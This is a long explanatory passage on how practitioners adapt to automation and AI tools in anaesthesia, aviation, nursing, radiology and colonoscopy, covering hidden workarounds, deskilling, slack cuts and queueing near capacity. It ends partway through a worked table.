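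The old equipment was a set of separate devices, each displaying one kind of measurement. The new monitor combined these displays on one screen and let users choose among many windows and menus. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes the drawbacks of this flexibility. A physician could see only a small part of the data at once. To compare two related readings, she might have to find them one after the other, and she had to close old windows before they hid something important.

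These chores become more frequent when a patient is unstable, because the physician needs more information and has less time to look for it. In 1989 Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that helps when people have time to spare and adds work when they are busiest. Cook and Woods found the same pattern in the operating room.

Average workload can hide the problem. Suppose the monitor saves an anaesthetist one minute of work in each of ten quiet ten-minute periods but adds four minutes to the busiest period. She saves six minutes over the whole operation. But if she already had nine minutes of work in that period, she now has thirteen minutes of work to do in ten, so she has to postpone or drop something.

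### Changing the device or changing the work

Cook and Woods sorted the physicians' responses into two kinds. In system tailoring, people change the device or its setup so they can keep working as before. In task tailoring, they change how they work to suit the device. The table gives examples of both from the account by Woods and colleagues.

| Difficulty | System tailoring | Task tailoring |
|---|---|---|
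| Windows hide or move important readings | Keep the windows in one fixed layout | Learn to clear the screen before a critical phase |
| The device needs attention at busy moments | Set it up in advance to need as little as possible | Do the necessary keying in quiet periods |
| There are too many menus to remember | Leave many of the options unused | Learn one route through the menus and keep to it |

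The physicians gave up many of the new monitor's supposed advantages for a fixed layout, which kept each reading in one place, much as the old separate devices had. This was sensible for someone who has to find a blood pressure reading quickly, but it means that a hospital may buy a flexible system and use it only in a simple way.

Physicians tailored the monitor as a group as well as individually. When a group settles on one standard setup, a colleague who takes over mid-operation knows where to look. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an account of a new computer system in heart surgery, suggests that designers can learn how users handle information by studying this tailoring. A fixed layout, for instance, suggests that physicians find readings partly by their position, so a designer could keep the positions fixed from the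 start.

Twenty-two operations are enough to see how physicians adapted, but far too few to tell whether their patients were any safer. Cases where tailoring failed are more useful for judging safety.

### Where tailoring stopped working

The heart surgery case described earlier, which involved a drug pump, was one of a series of similar incidents. The pump counted drops and adjusted the flow to match a target, and a physician might have as many as six set up for one patient. It had a small display and three buttons, each with several functions. The same fault could produce different alarm messages, depending on operating modes that the display didn't show. Alarms were most frequent as patients came off bypass, when the physicians were busiest.

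The physicians knew that a mistake in setting up the pump could cause trouble later, and they took precautions, but according to Woods and colleagues these were largely ineffective. The physicians could change how they prepared the pump, but they couldn't make it show whether the drug was flowing. As in the earlier case, they still avoided harm in every incident by treating the patient without finding the cause.

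Airline pilots can instead stop using the machine. A flight management computer steers the aircraft according to the pilots' typed instructions, and the one that Woods and colleagues describe offered at least five ways to change altitude. Pilots tended to become skilled in only some of its modes. When air traffic controllers changed their instructions often, as they do in crowded airspace, pilots switched to simpler and more direct control, which they called "escaping" from the computer.

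Practitioners can escape trouble only if they notice in time that something is wrong. In January 1992, the crew of an airliner approaching Strasbourg apparently entered 33 to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The crew had less than a minute to notice before the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 people. British Airways' head of safety, Captain Seaman, later reported a similar incident at his airline and two recorded by another.

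Seaman also learned that his airline's training captains had developed their own lessons to prevent this confusion. The captains couldn't redesign the cockpit, so the lessons were a reasonable response, but they protected only the pilots who took them, and only against one confusion of modes. Seaman objected that the industry was using people's adaptability to make up for a fault that remained in the system. Woods and colleagues call such tailoring brittle, meaning it works in some circumstances and fails in others.

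### Bainbridge's argument

Pilots can escape from a computer only if they can still fly without it. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this kind of ability tends to fade. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
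2. The remaining tasks include checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.
3. To take over, the operator needs practised control skills, a good knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its current state.
4. People gain and keep all three by controlling the process, which the automatic system now does for them.
5. When the automatic system needs help, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

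She concluded that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. This conclusion depends mostly on the second and fourth premises. Lost skill doesn't matter if nobody ever has to take over, and people who keep their skill by some other means can cope when they have to take over.

The fourth premise rests partly on studies of plant operators. Experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and then overcorrected. Bainbridge argued that an expert who had only watched the process for a long time could become like a beginner again. They might also be unable to tell whether the process was going wrong because of a fault or because of their own clumsy corrections.

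Operators lose their up-to-date picture of the plant even faster than they lose their skill. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing before they took over. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

These losses can go unnoticed for years after a plant is automated, because its first operators learned the job by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. A trial in the first few years could therefore make the new arrangement look safer than it will be once the manually trained operators retire.

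If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the person monitoring it can't check each decision as it happens. At best, they can judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the person should judge the result against.

Bainbridge also relied on laboratory research in which people couldn't watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. This finding doesn't apply to every control room. The nuclear operators whom Mumaw, Roth and their colleagues observed were busy sorting harmless changes from important ones, and Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice. Her argument is strongest for systems that almost never need an operator to intervene. She concluded that the most successful automation may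 require the greatest investment in training.

She suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought a plant that can shut down cheaply and safely should do so automatically, so that operators don't have to take over suddenly.

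Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She told the story to show how much skill matters to people, but the operators were also getting the practice that automation had taken away. The managers may have had good reasons for stopping them, since manual control can be less efficient or less safe. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and equipment design, which specialists also use to reduce human variability, and argues that few of these measures would work unless people varied what they did.

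### Barcodes on the ward

Hospitals introduced barcode systems to catch mistakes just before a patient receives a drug. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and the computer checks both against the doctor's order. It warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match.

Emily Patterson, Richard Cook and Marta Render (2002) studied the system in US veterans' hospitals, in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding in Medication Administration*. They observed seven nurses at one hospital for 21 hours before it introduced the system, and 26 nurses at three hospitals for 60 hours afterwards. They found five unwanted side effects:

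- The computer removed some drugs from the nurses' lists automatically, which confused them.
- Nurses and doctors coordinated less well.
- Nurses dropped some steps to save work when they were busy.
- When goals conflicted, nurses gave more priority to the activities that the system monitored.
- Nurses found it harder to depart from the usual sequence when a patient needed something different.

The fourth effect is easy to overlook because it can look like an improvement. If the computer records late doses but not the time a nurse spends with a frightened patient, she has a reason to give the doses first. The punctuality figures may then improve while unrecorded care gets worse. The study was too small to measure whether the system prevented more errors than it caused, and Patterson and her colleagues presented the side effects as problems to fix.

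Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied the dropped steps more closely in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They shadowed nurses at five hospitals, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed the computer's records of overridden warnings. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. The causes included torn or smudged labels, wet or chewed wristbands, run-down scanner batteries, failed wireless connections, drugs without barcodes and emergencies.

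Most of these causes are faults in equipment or supplies, so telling nurses to be more careful would do little to fix them. But a workaround can have a good reason and still defeat the check, as the table shows for three workarounds.

| Workaround | What the computer can still check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a copy of the patient's barcode from a cart, doorframe or belt ring | Whether the drug matches that patient's order | Whether that patient is the one receiving it |
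| Scan drugs for several patients in advance and carry them on one cart | Whether each drug matched an order when the nurse scanned it | Whether the nurse gives each drug to the right patient |
| Override a warning | Whether the drug matches the order | Whether the nurse was right to go ahead |

Suppose a nurse carries copies of two patients' barcodes on a ring. She scans the first patient's barcode and drug, which match, but then gives the drug to the second patient by mistake. The computer records a correct dose. A nurse could make the same mistake in a hospital without barcodes, but there wouldn't be an electronic record wrongly showing that the dose was correct.

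Nurses overrode warnings for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medications charted. These rates don't measure errors, because a nurse may override a warning when the label is unreadable but the drug is correct, or when she wrongly thinks the drug is correct. The rates also miss the first two workarounds in the table, which the computer records as ordinary scans. A hospital that pressed nurses to scan every time could lower its override rate but unknowingly encourage them to keep more copies of the barcodes.

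### Following an expert system or steering it

Barcode systems only check what a nurse is about to do, but other machines give people instructions for their next step. Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied one in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987). This expert system, a program that applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, helped technicians find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program determined what to investigate, the technician took measurements and answered its questions, and the program then gave a diagnosis.

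The technicians had different levels of experience, and none had helped to develop the program. Its designers had treated the technician as a source of data, but technicians had to do more than supply data. Some instructions left out details that the technician had to fill in. Technicians sometimes made a mistake in a measurement or an answer, and the program had no good way to recover. Some faults involved conditions that the program's rules didn't cover.

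Technicians who followed the program passively could pursue a wrong diagnosis for a long time, because it kept building on whatever answers they had given. Those who steered it did better because they considered the purpose of its questions, noticed when a question made no sense for the equipment at hand, and used their own knowledge to correct the diagnosis. The designers had expected the program to make up for the technicians' shortcomings, but the technicians also had to correct its errors.

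Technicians who steered may have known more about the equipment to begin with, so the study can't show how much the steering itself helped. A less experienced technician might not do well by copying them, because someone who steers without understanding the equipment could turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

Bainbridge pointed out that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working things out for themselves. A technician who always follows the advice may therefore never learn enough to steer the computer. Developers who supervise coding agents now face much the same choice between following and steering.

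### How clinicians made early AI tools usable

The expert system's rules could at least be written down. Many newer medical tools learn patterns from large numbers of past cases, and even their developers often can't explain why a patient gets a particular score. The practitioner who receives the score has to decide what to do with it.

In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied an early example, Sepsis Watch. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used this system to predict which emergency patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Specialist nurses watched the predictions on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctors about high-risk patients.

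On paper, the nurses only had to pass on a score, but they also looked at the patient's record before calling so that they could answer questions. They learned when a doctor was likely to be free to talk, and how to raise the possibility of sepsis without appearing to tell the doctor what to do. Elish and Watkins called this repair work because it mended working relationships that the new tool had disrupted.

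Cook and Woods described task tailoring mainly as a change in how individuals think through their work. A later account by Woods, Dekker and colleagues explicitly includes changes in how people collaborate, which fits the Duke nurses better. The same predictions would probably have been less useful if the hospital had given the nurses less time for these calls.

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital, which used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI's results came without explanations and sometimes differed from the radiologists' own. Only the radiologists who looked for lung cancer consistently used the results in their final judgements. When they disagreed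 with the AI, they went back to the image and tried to work out what might explain its result.

The other two departments had AI tools but largely decided without them. That may have been reasonable, because checking an opaque result takes time. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Requiring clinicians to consult AI advice may therefore do little for a hospital unless they have the time and knowledge to question it.

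### What clinicians now do with AI advice

Much larger studies now show how often clinicians change their minds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Nora Eisemann, Stefan Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 460,000 women in Germany's breast screening programme. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. The software labelled many examinations as normal. If a radiologist marked an examination as unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

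The prompt appeared in 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of these, and the women later received 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations for further discussion even though the software had labelled them normal, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

These radiologists rejected almost three-quarters of the software's prompts, so they weren't just following it. It is harder to judge whether they rejected the right ones, because some of those women may have had cancers that would only appear later. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and although the researchers adjusted for this, they can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

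Clinicians can also change their work before any advice arrives. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues at the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health and at OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A large language model assistant read the clinicians' notes during a visit and gave a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible safety problem that the clinician should review before continuing. Penda also coached its clinicians and tracked how they responded.

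Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Over the study, the share of these clinicians' visits that initially triggered a red signal fell from about 45% to 35%. They seem to have learned to avoid the warnings, which is the opposite of the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared.

However, a clinician can avoid a warning either by examining the patient more thoroughly or by learning which words in the notes keep the signal green. The lower error rates suggest that at least some of the change was real, although the reviewers also had to work from the notes. Patients' own reports showed no statistically significant difference. OpenAI made the underlying model and took part in the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

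### Signs of lost skill

The best-known measurement of a possible loss of skill comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and the AI software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

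Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without the software, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the entire drop, doctors working without it after the change would have missed adenomas in about one more patient out of every 17.

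Other explanations are possible. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The second explanation has some support, because doctors using the software found adenomas in only about 25% of patients. That is lower than the rate before the software arrived, even though other trials have generally found that such software increases detection.

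Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. Someone used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively when the boxes are missing, and might recover quickly if reminded. The study can't separate this habit from a real loss of ability.

The distinction affects what a hospital should do. Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was regular practice without the automatic system, but the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software. If the software did cause the fall, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it. A hospital could learn more by following the same doctors for longer, recording how busy they are, and testing them on the same recorded examinations before and after they start using the software.

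## Why designers and managers do not see the adjustments

Managers and designers often work from the official description of a task, because people who adjust their work leave few signs of it. A manager who planned shifts for Duke's sepsis nurses from the official description of their task would have allowed no time for reading patients' records or judging when a doctor was free to talk.

### Skilled work looks easy

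David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call one cause the law of fluency. People who have adapted well to their work do it so smoothly that an onlooker can't see how hard it is.

Patterson and Wears (2015), in *Resilience and precarious success*, describe a hospital pharmacy that prepares chemotherapy and other high-risk drugs for children. Demand had risen sharply while the pharmacy's resources stayed the same. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, also titled *Resilience and Precarious Success*, one expert pharmacist kept up by mixing stable drugs a day ahead and leaving the pharmacy door ajar so that he could overhear which children on the ward were getting worse. The pharmacy had gone for some time without a serious adverse event, and the hospital's leaders misjudged how much effort this took. They seem to have taken silence as good news because they assumed they would hear about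 anything important.

The law is hard to test because work that looks smooth may also be easy. An observer needs a separate measure of effort to tell the difference, such as the second control task that researchers gave to pilots. The pharmacy is also a single case, and a minor error had already led its staff to examine their own work. It shows that fluent work can mislead leaders, but not how often this happens.

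Designers also have trouble seeing the adjustments. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, argues that they tend to expect a new machine to take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice the rest changes too, and practitioners work around whatever is awkward because they are responsible for the result, so the designers see a product that works. When a workaround fails, reviewers often blame human error, so the designers may not learn what was wrong with the product even after an accident.

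Trials can mislead in the same way. Goff, Hodgson and colleagues (2021), in *Ambiguous workarounds in policy piloting in the NHS*, interviewed people involved in a pilot to extend access to general practice in England. The pilot depended on sharing data between organisations whose computer systems were incompatible. Workarounds could help the pilot succeed but undermine daily work later. An evaluator who checked only whether the pilot met its goals might credit the technology with what the staff had done.

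### Problems that nurses fix and forget

The best measurements of how often problems go unreported come from Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*. They analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They counted 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or didn't need to do. The other 166 were problems, in which a nurse lacked something she needed or something got in her way.

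For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to do to continue the patient's care. They went further for just 7%, even by Tucker and Edmondson's lenient standard, which counted any action that drew attention to the problem.

One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and the people who supplied the linen had no reason to change anything. By contrast, a cancer nurse took the rare step of phoning the manager of an intensive care unit to explain that one of the manager's staff had wrongly left a specialised bed behind. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

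Laziness doesn't explain the 93%, because nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed an average of 45 minutes late, unpaid, to finish their work. The unpaid time also hid the extra work the problems caused, since a manager who compared the roster with the payroll would have seen a shift that went to plan.

Reporting also takes time. The nurses met between five and six problems in an average eight-hour shift. If each report took ten minutes, a nurse who reported every problem would spend nearly an hour reporting, compared with about 33 minutes coping with failures. Any benefit would come later, and much of it would go to other people.

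Fixing problems on one's own can also be satisfying. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that the most experienced nurses in Tucker's research were especially good at this. If so, managers may hear least about these problems from the nurses who understand them best.

A third of the observation took place at one hospital, though Tucker and Edmondson found the same basic pattern at the others. The study also doesn't show how many problems nurses should report. If ten nurses run into the same shortage, one report may be enough.

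### Changes that people keep quiet about

Tucker and Edmondson also interviewed twelve nurses. About 70% of them believed that their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone, and asking for help could make a nurse look incompetent.

People have more reason to keep quiet if they have broken a rule. St Emlyn's, an emergency medicine blog, argues that NHS managers who learn of a workaround often just call it non-compliant, so staff say nothing to protect their workarounds. This is the blog's opinion, but staff can point to cases that justify their fear. According to Psych Safety, the staff of the children's pharmacy were acutely aware of Eric Cropp, an Ohio pharmacist who went to prison for manslaughter after a fatal chemotherapy error in an understaffed pharmacy.

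Adaptations can go unnoticed even when nobody is afraid. In *Underground adaptations*, Perry and Wears (2012) present two cases from hospital emergency departments, which must constantly adapt to uncertainty and change. They argue that many of these adaptations are unofficial because nobody can specify them in advance and the official models of healthcare work don't include or acknowledge them.

These reasons still apply after a department has come to depend on an adaptation. Staffing plans omit the work because it doesn't officially exist, so nobody budgets for it or trains newcomers to do it. If staff asked for recognition, they would have to admit that the official process didn't work. A manager might then forbid their method before finding a replacement, which would harm them more the more they relied on it.

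### What each source of information can show

Managers who distrust the manual often ask staff how they really work, but the answers may be incomplete. Steven Shorrock uses the term "work as disclosed" for what people are prepared to tell others about how they work, and distinguishes it from work as prescribed and work as imagined. In an article for Patient Safety Learning, an NHS safety manager who applies Shorrock's terms to the health service points out that staff adjust their account to the listener. A nurse might tell a colleague about a shortcut but not mention it to a regulator.

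The table compares four common sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | What the organisation requires | Whether staff have the time, people and equipment it assumes |
| Log | What someone entered, and often when | Steps that nobody entered, and why people took them |
| Interview | Reasons, worries and past events | Habits people no longer notice, and things they prefer to hide |
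| Observation | What people do and what interrupts them | Their reasoning, rare events, and what they do when nobody is watching |

Logs can look more objective than they are. Scanning a copied barcode leaves the same record as scanning the patient's wristband, and the Washington control tower's log omitted some changes of position.

Video gives researchers a more detailed record that they can replay. *The importance of understanding work-as-done* (Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton, 2023) describes a study that filmed simulated job interviews with three fixed cameras. The recruiters were experienced, but the candidates were students who wanted practice and feedback, and there was no job to fill. The recordings can show what the participants did, but the participants might have behaved differently with a job at stake.

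### Cutting slack that looks unused

A manager who can't see adjustments may remove the time or staff that make them possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people work in a pharmacy like the one Patterson and Wears studied. Each takes 30 minutes to prepare a dose, so together they can prepare 12 between 9 a.m. and noon, when the ward needs them. The ward usually orders 10 but orders 16 on one morning in ten. In the quiet afternoons, they mix up to six stable doses for the next day. This lets them supply up to 18 doses on a busy morning, so every dose arrives on time.

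Their manager sees a year of punctual doses and two people who seem to have little to do after lunch. She moves one of them to another department in the afternoons. The other then has to cover the pharmacy alone, so he or she stops mixing drugs ahead. Nothing goes wrong at first, because two people can still prepare 10 doses in a morning. There is a 35% chance that two working weeks pass without a busy morning, and by then the manager may have reported a saving.

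On the first busy morning, the pharmacy's two pharmacists, spending 30 minutes on each dose, can prepare only 12 of the 16 doses by noon, and the last children wait until 1 p.m. The pharmacists could finish all 16 on time by spending 22.5 minutes on each dose, perhaps by shortening their checks. The records would then look as good as before, and the manager would have no reason to reverse the cut.

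Goff and colleagues cite Morrison's 2015 study of manufacturing, which found a similar pattern over a longer period. Workers' short-term responses to a heavier workload helped create and sustain resource shortages.

Some slack is unused, and a manager can't keep every quiet hour. Before cutting one, she can ask what people do in it and look at the busiest days as well as the average. She can also try the cut long enough to include several busy mornings, and measure the time spent on each dose as well as punctuality.

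### Methods that reveal adjustments

Direct observation suits frequent, routine changes, like those in the London hospital wards. But an observer might watch for weeks without seeing a major emergency, and watching someone doesn't reveal what they expected to happen.

Process tracing, which Cook and Woods used to study heart surgery, also captures practitioners' reasoning, but it requires such a detailed record of each case that studies tend to cover only a few.

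To study rare events, researchers can use the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks an experienced person to recall a difficult incident, and together they build a timeline. They then discuss what the person noticed at each decision, what else they considered and what a novice might have done. The method can cover events that no observer saw, but it depends on memory and on what people are willing to disclose.

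The functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, which Hollnagel developed, shows how adjustments affect one another. The analyst lists the activities in a process, which the method calls functions. Each function can have up to six aspects:

- Input, which starts the function or is what it works on.
- Output, which is its result.
- Preconditions, which have to hold before it can begin.
- Resources, which it needs or uses up.
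- Time, such as a deadline or a limit on how long it can take.
- Control, such as a rule or a supervisor's instructions.

The analyst then links two functions wherever the output of the first supplies any of the other five aspects of the second. In the invented pharmacy, the drugs mixed in the afternoon are an output that becomes a resource for the next morning's work. The manager would have seen from a diagram with that link what the quiet afternoons were for. But FRAM only organises evidence, so the analyst still has to learn about the afternoon mixing by watching people or talking to them.

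### Comparing rules and practice on one ward

Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward*, used FRAM to study the use of physical restraints on a 38-bed neurological and neurosurgical ward, where patients can become confused and endanger themselves or others. One researcher observed the ward for ten days, then made one model of the hospital's protocol and another of what the nurses did. He and a colleague revised both models in discussions with the ward's nursing expert, a hospital safety adviser and three nurses.

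The restraint protocol set out a series of escalating steps and relied heavily on a physician's judgement. The nurses intervened earlier, watching for restlessness, an early sign of confusion, and distracting or comforting patients to try to avoid restraints. The protocol didn't mention restlessness and included little about how nurses drew on one another's experience to choose a measure. In one respect the ward was stricter than the protocol, because it required nurses to pass a practical test before they applied restraints.

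The nurses only sometimes filled in the separate electronic forms on restraint, and preferred to discuss patients at shift handover. Someone who read only the protocol and the forms would have missed much of the work that prevented restraint.

The researchers and nurses used the comparison to write a three-page working method based on five practical questions. A nurse-led group on the ward later applied the method to quality and safety problems.

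Tresfon and colleagues conclude that FRAM was very effective for comparing rules with practice. Their conclusion does not extend to whether patients became safer or nurses restrained them less often. The study covers one practice on one ward. The main researcher joined the nurses' group and worked with them daily, and other wards may struggle to repeat the study without someone in that role. The new document will also go out of date as the nurses keep adjusting how they work, so somebody will have to compare it with practice again.

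### When exposure does harm

An adjustment can become less useful once managers know about it. Dupret and Friborg, in *Workarounds in the Danish Health Sector*, regard invisible work in healthcare as a source of innovation. If managers turn a practice into a rule, nurses may have less room to suit it to each patient. Exposure can also harm the workers. The bank clerks could have lost their free time if managers had learned that the workload forecasts were deliberately wrong, and a nurse who carries copied barcodes might face discipline.

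But other people may bear the risks of a hidden practice without knowing about it. In urgent cases, the nurses on the neurological ward sometimes restrained a patient first and told the physician and family afterwards. A conversation at handover helps the next nurse, but it leaves no record for the family to question.

Researchers can reduce the harm by keeping their work separate from discipline. Tresfon and colleagues told the nurses that the study wouldn't assess how well they followed the protocol, and made the data anonymous. Tucker and Edmondson want managers to admit their own errors and act on what staff tell them. One nurse they interviewed said that colleagues used to suggest changes but had stopped because nobody seemed to listen. St Emlyn's warns that schemes for sharing lessons can turn into performance management, in which staff report polished successes and hide the rest. Staff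 will probably judge any promise that they can speak safely by what happens to the first person who reveals something awkward.

Managers also don't need to know every detail. The pharmacy manager has to know that quiet afternoons make busy mornings possible, but she can protect the afternoons without writing a rule about the pharmacy door. To stop a practice that is itself dangerous, however, such as one nurse signing for both people in a drug check, a manager has to know exactly what is happening.

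## What happens when demand outruns the capacity to adjust

Hidden adjustments keep results steady only while the people making them have time and energy to spare. Once all their capacity is in use, they have to delay or drop further work, a state that safety researchers call saturation. Delays become long well before that point.

### Waiting times near full capacity

Suppose one person answers requests and can deal with 20 an hour on average, or one every three minutes. Write μ for this rate and λ for the average number of requests that arrive each hour. If λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is

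mean time = 1/(μ − λ)

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of time the person is busy | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 24 | 100% | No stable average, because the backlog grows by about 4 an hour |

Between the second and third rows, the number of requests rises by 19% but the time quadruples. This happens because requests bunch together by chance, and the person can't save an idle five minutes for a later rush. The busier they are, the fewer gaps they have in which to catch up.

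The formula applies when requests arrive independently of one another, most are quick to answer and a few are slow (an exponential distribution), nobody gives up waiting, and both rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. Real work seldom meets all these conditions, and some departures from them shorten the wait. If every request took exactly three minutes, the wait before the person started on each one would be half as long. Waits are also shorter when several people share one queue than when one person, equally busy, works alone. But no arrangement of the queue helps if demand stays above total capacity.

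The backlog from a surge remains after the surge ends. If a person can handle 20 requests an hour, two hours at 24 an hour add about 8 requests to the backlog. Clearing those 8 takes about two hours if arrivals then fall to 16 an hour, but about eight hours if they fall only to 19.

### Steady results and a shrinking reserve

The formula also assumes that the person works at a constant speed. People usually speed up or simplify their work as demand grows, like the air traffic controllers who switched to standard routes, so an onlooker may see no delay until the workers can't speed up or simplify any further.

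In medicine, a patient decompensates when the body can no longer make up for a failing organ. Safety researchers use the word for the same pattern in other systems. At first, people or machines offset a growing disturbance so well that performance hardly changes. Then they run out of ways to offset it, and performance drops suddenly.

Suppose ice is building up on one wing of an aircraft flying on autopilot. The autopilot can offset up to 20 units of imbalance, and the imbalance grows by one unit a minute. The aircraft flies level for 20 minutes and then starts to roll. A pilot who watches only the wings sees no difference between minute 2 and minute 19, although the autopilot's reserve has fallen from 18 units to 1. If the autopilot disconnects at its limit, the pilot must offset all 20 units at once.

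The signs of trouble come late because the pilot is watching the result, which the autopilot is holding steady. The position of the controls would have shown it much earlier. The manager in the pharmacy example had the same problem because she judged the pharmacy by its doses, which arrived on time.

### Hospitals with no spare bed

Cook and Rasmussen took the phrase "going solid" from nuclear power slang. A steam boiler normally contains both water and steam. If it fills completely with water, its behavior changes suddenly, and it becomes hazardous and hard to control. Steam compresses and absorbs small disturbances. Without it, they can cause large changes in pressure because water barely compresses.

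Spare beds protect a hospital in a similar way. Units are usually loosely coupled, meaning that events in one have little effect on the others. If intensive care is full, staff can keep a critically ill patient in the emergency department or the recovery room for a while. When those are full too, the units become tightly coupled. In the case described earlier, a patient couldn't leave the operating room because a man on an ordinary ward was waiting for a lift home. One free bed on the ward, in intensive care or in recovery would have let the patient leave.

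In Rasmussen's diagram, going solid makes the operating point move more. A normally trivial event can then push a hospital over the boundary if it was already working close to it. Cook and Rasmussen argue that going solid makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, without directly causing them. They also warn that information technology can couple units more tightly.

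The evidence for this claim comes from cases that clinicians and administrators provided, not from accident counts. A hospital could test the claim by comparing cancelled operations and complications on days when every unit was full with those on days when some had room, after adjusting for how sick the patients were.

### When the backlog slows people down

A simple queue recovers once demand falls. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) describes a system that may not. It starts from two accidents in which people faced many small problems, most of which they knew how to handle. In 1977, two airliners collided at Tenerife, killing 583 people. A diversion, drifting cloud, a narrow runway and unclear radio messages had repeatedly interrupted the crew of one of the aircraft, who were also running out of permitted duty time. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian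 airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's crew had about seven minutes to decide what the aircraft was, during a gun battle and with one of their own guns jammed.

The model deals only with interruptions for which people already have a suitable response. It measures them in mental steps, so an aircraft with a mechanical fault counts for more than a routine arrival. It has four parts:

- Interruptions pending, P, rise with the arrival rate A and fall with the resolution rate R, so dP/dt = A − R.
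- The rate at which people would need to work is D = P/T, where T is how quickly they want to clear what is pending.
- Stress is s = D/N, where N is their normal rate.
- The resolution rate is R = N · f(s), where f first rises with stress and then falls.

R counts only interruptions that people resolve correctly. If they make a mistake, the interruption stays in P and keeps adding to the stress.

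Rudolph and Repenning drew f as a curve, so this worked example assumes that f(s) = s(3 − s)/2 for stress between 0 and 3, and zero above that. With their values of 10 interruptions a minute for N and one minute for T, this gives R = P(30 − P)/20.

If 10 interruptions arrive each minute, the team resolves them at the same rate when either 10 or 20 are pending. The lower level is stable because a few extra interruptions make the team work faster, which brings the number back down. The upper level is the tipping point, beyond which each extra interruption slows the team and lets more accumulate.

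Suppose a burst of either 9 or 11 extra interruptions arrives at once, and arrivals then return to 10 a minute.

| Minutes after the burst | Burst of 9: pending | Burst of 9: resolved per minute | Burst of 11: pending | Burst of 11: resolved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 21.0 | 9.5 |
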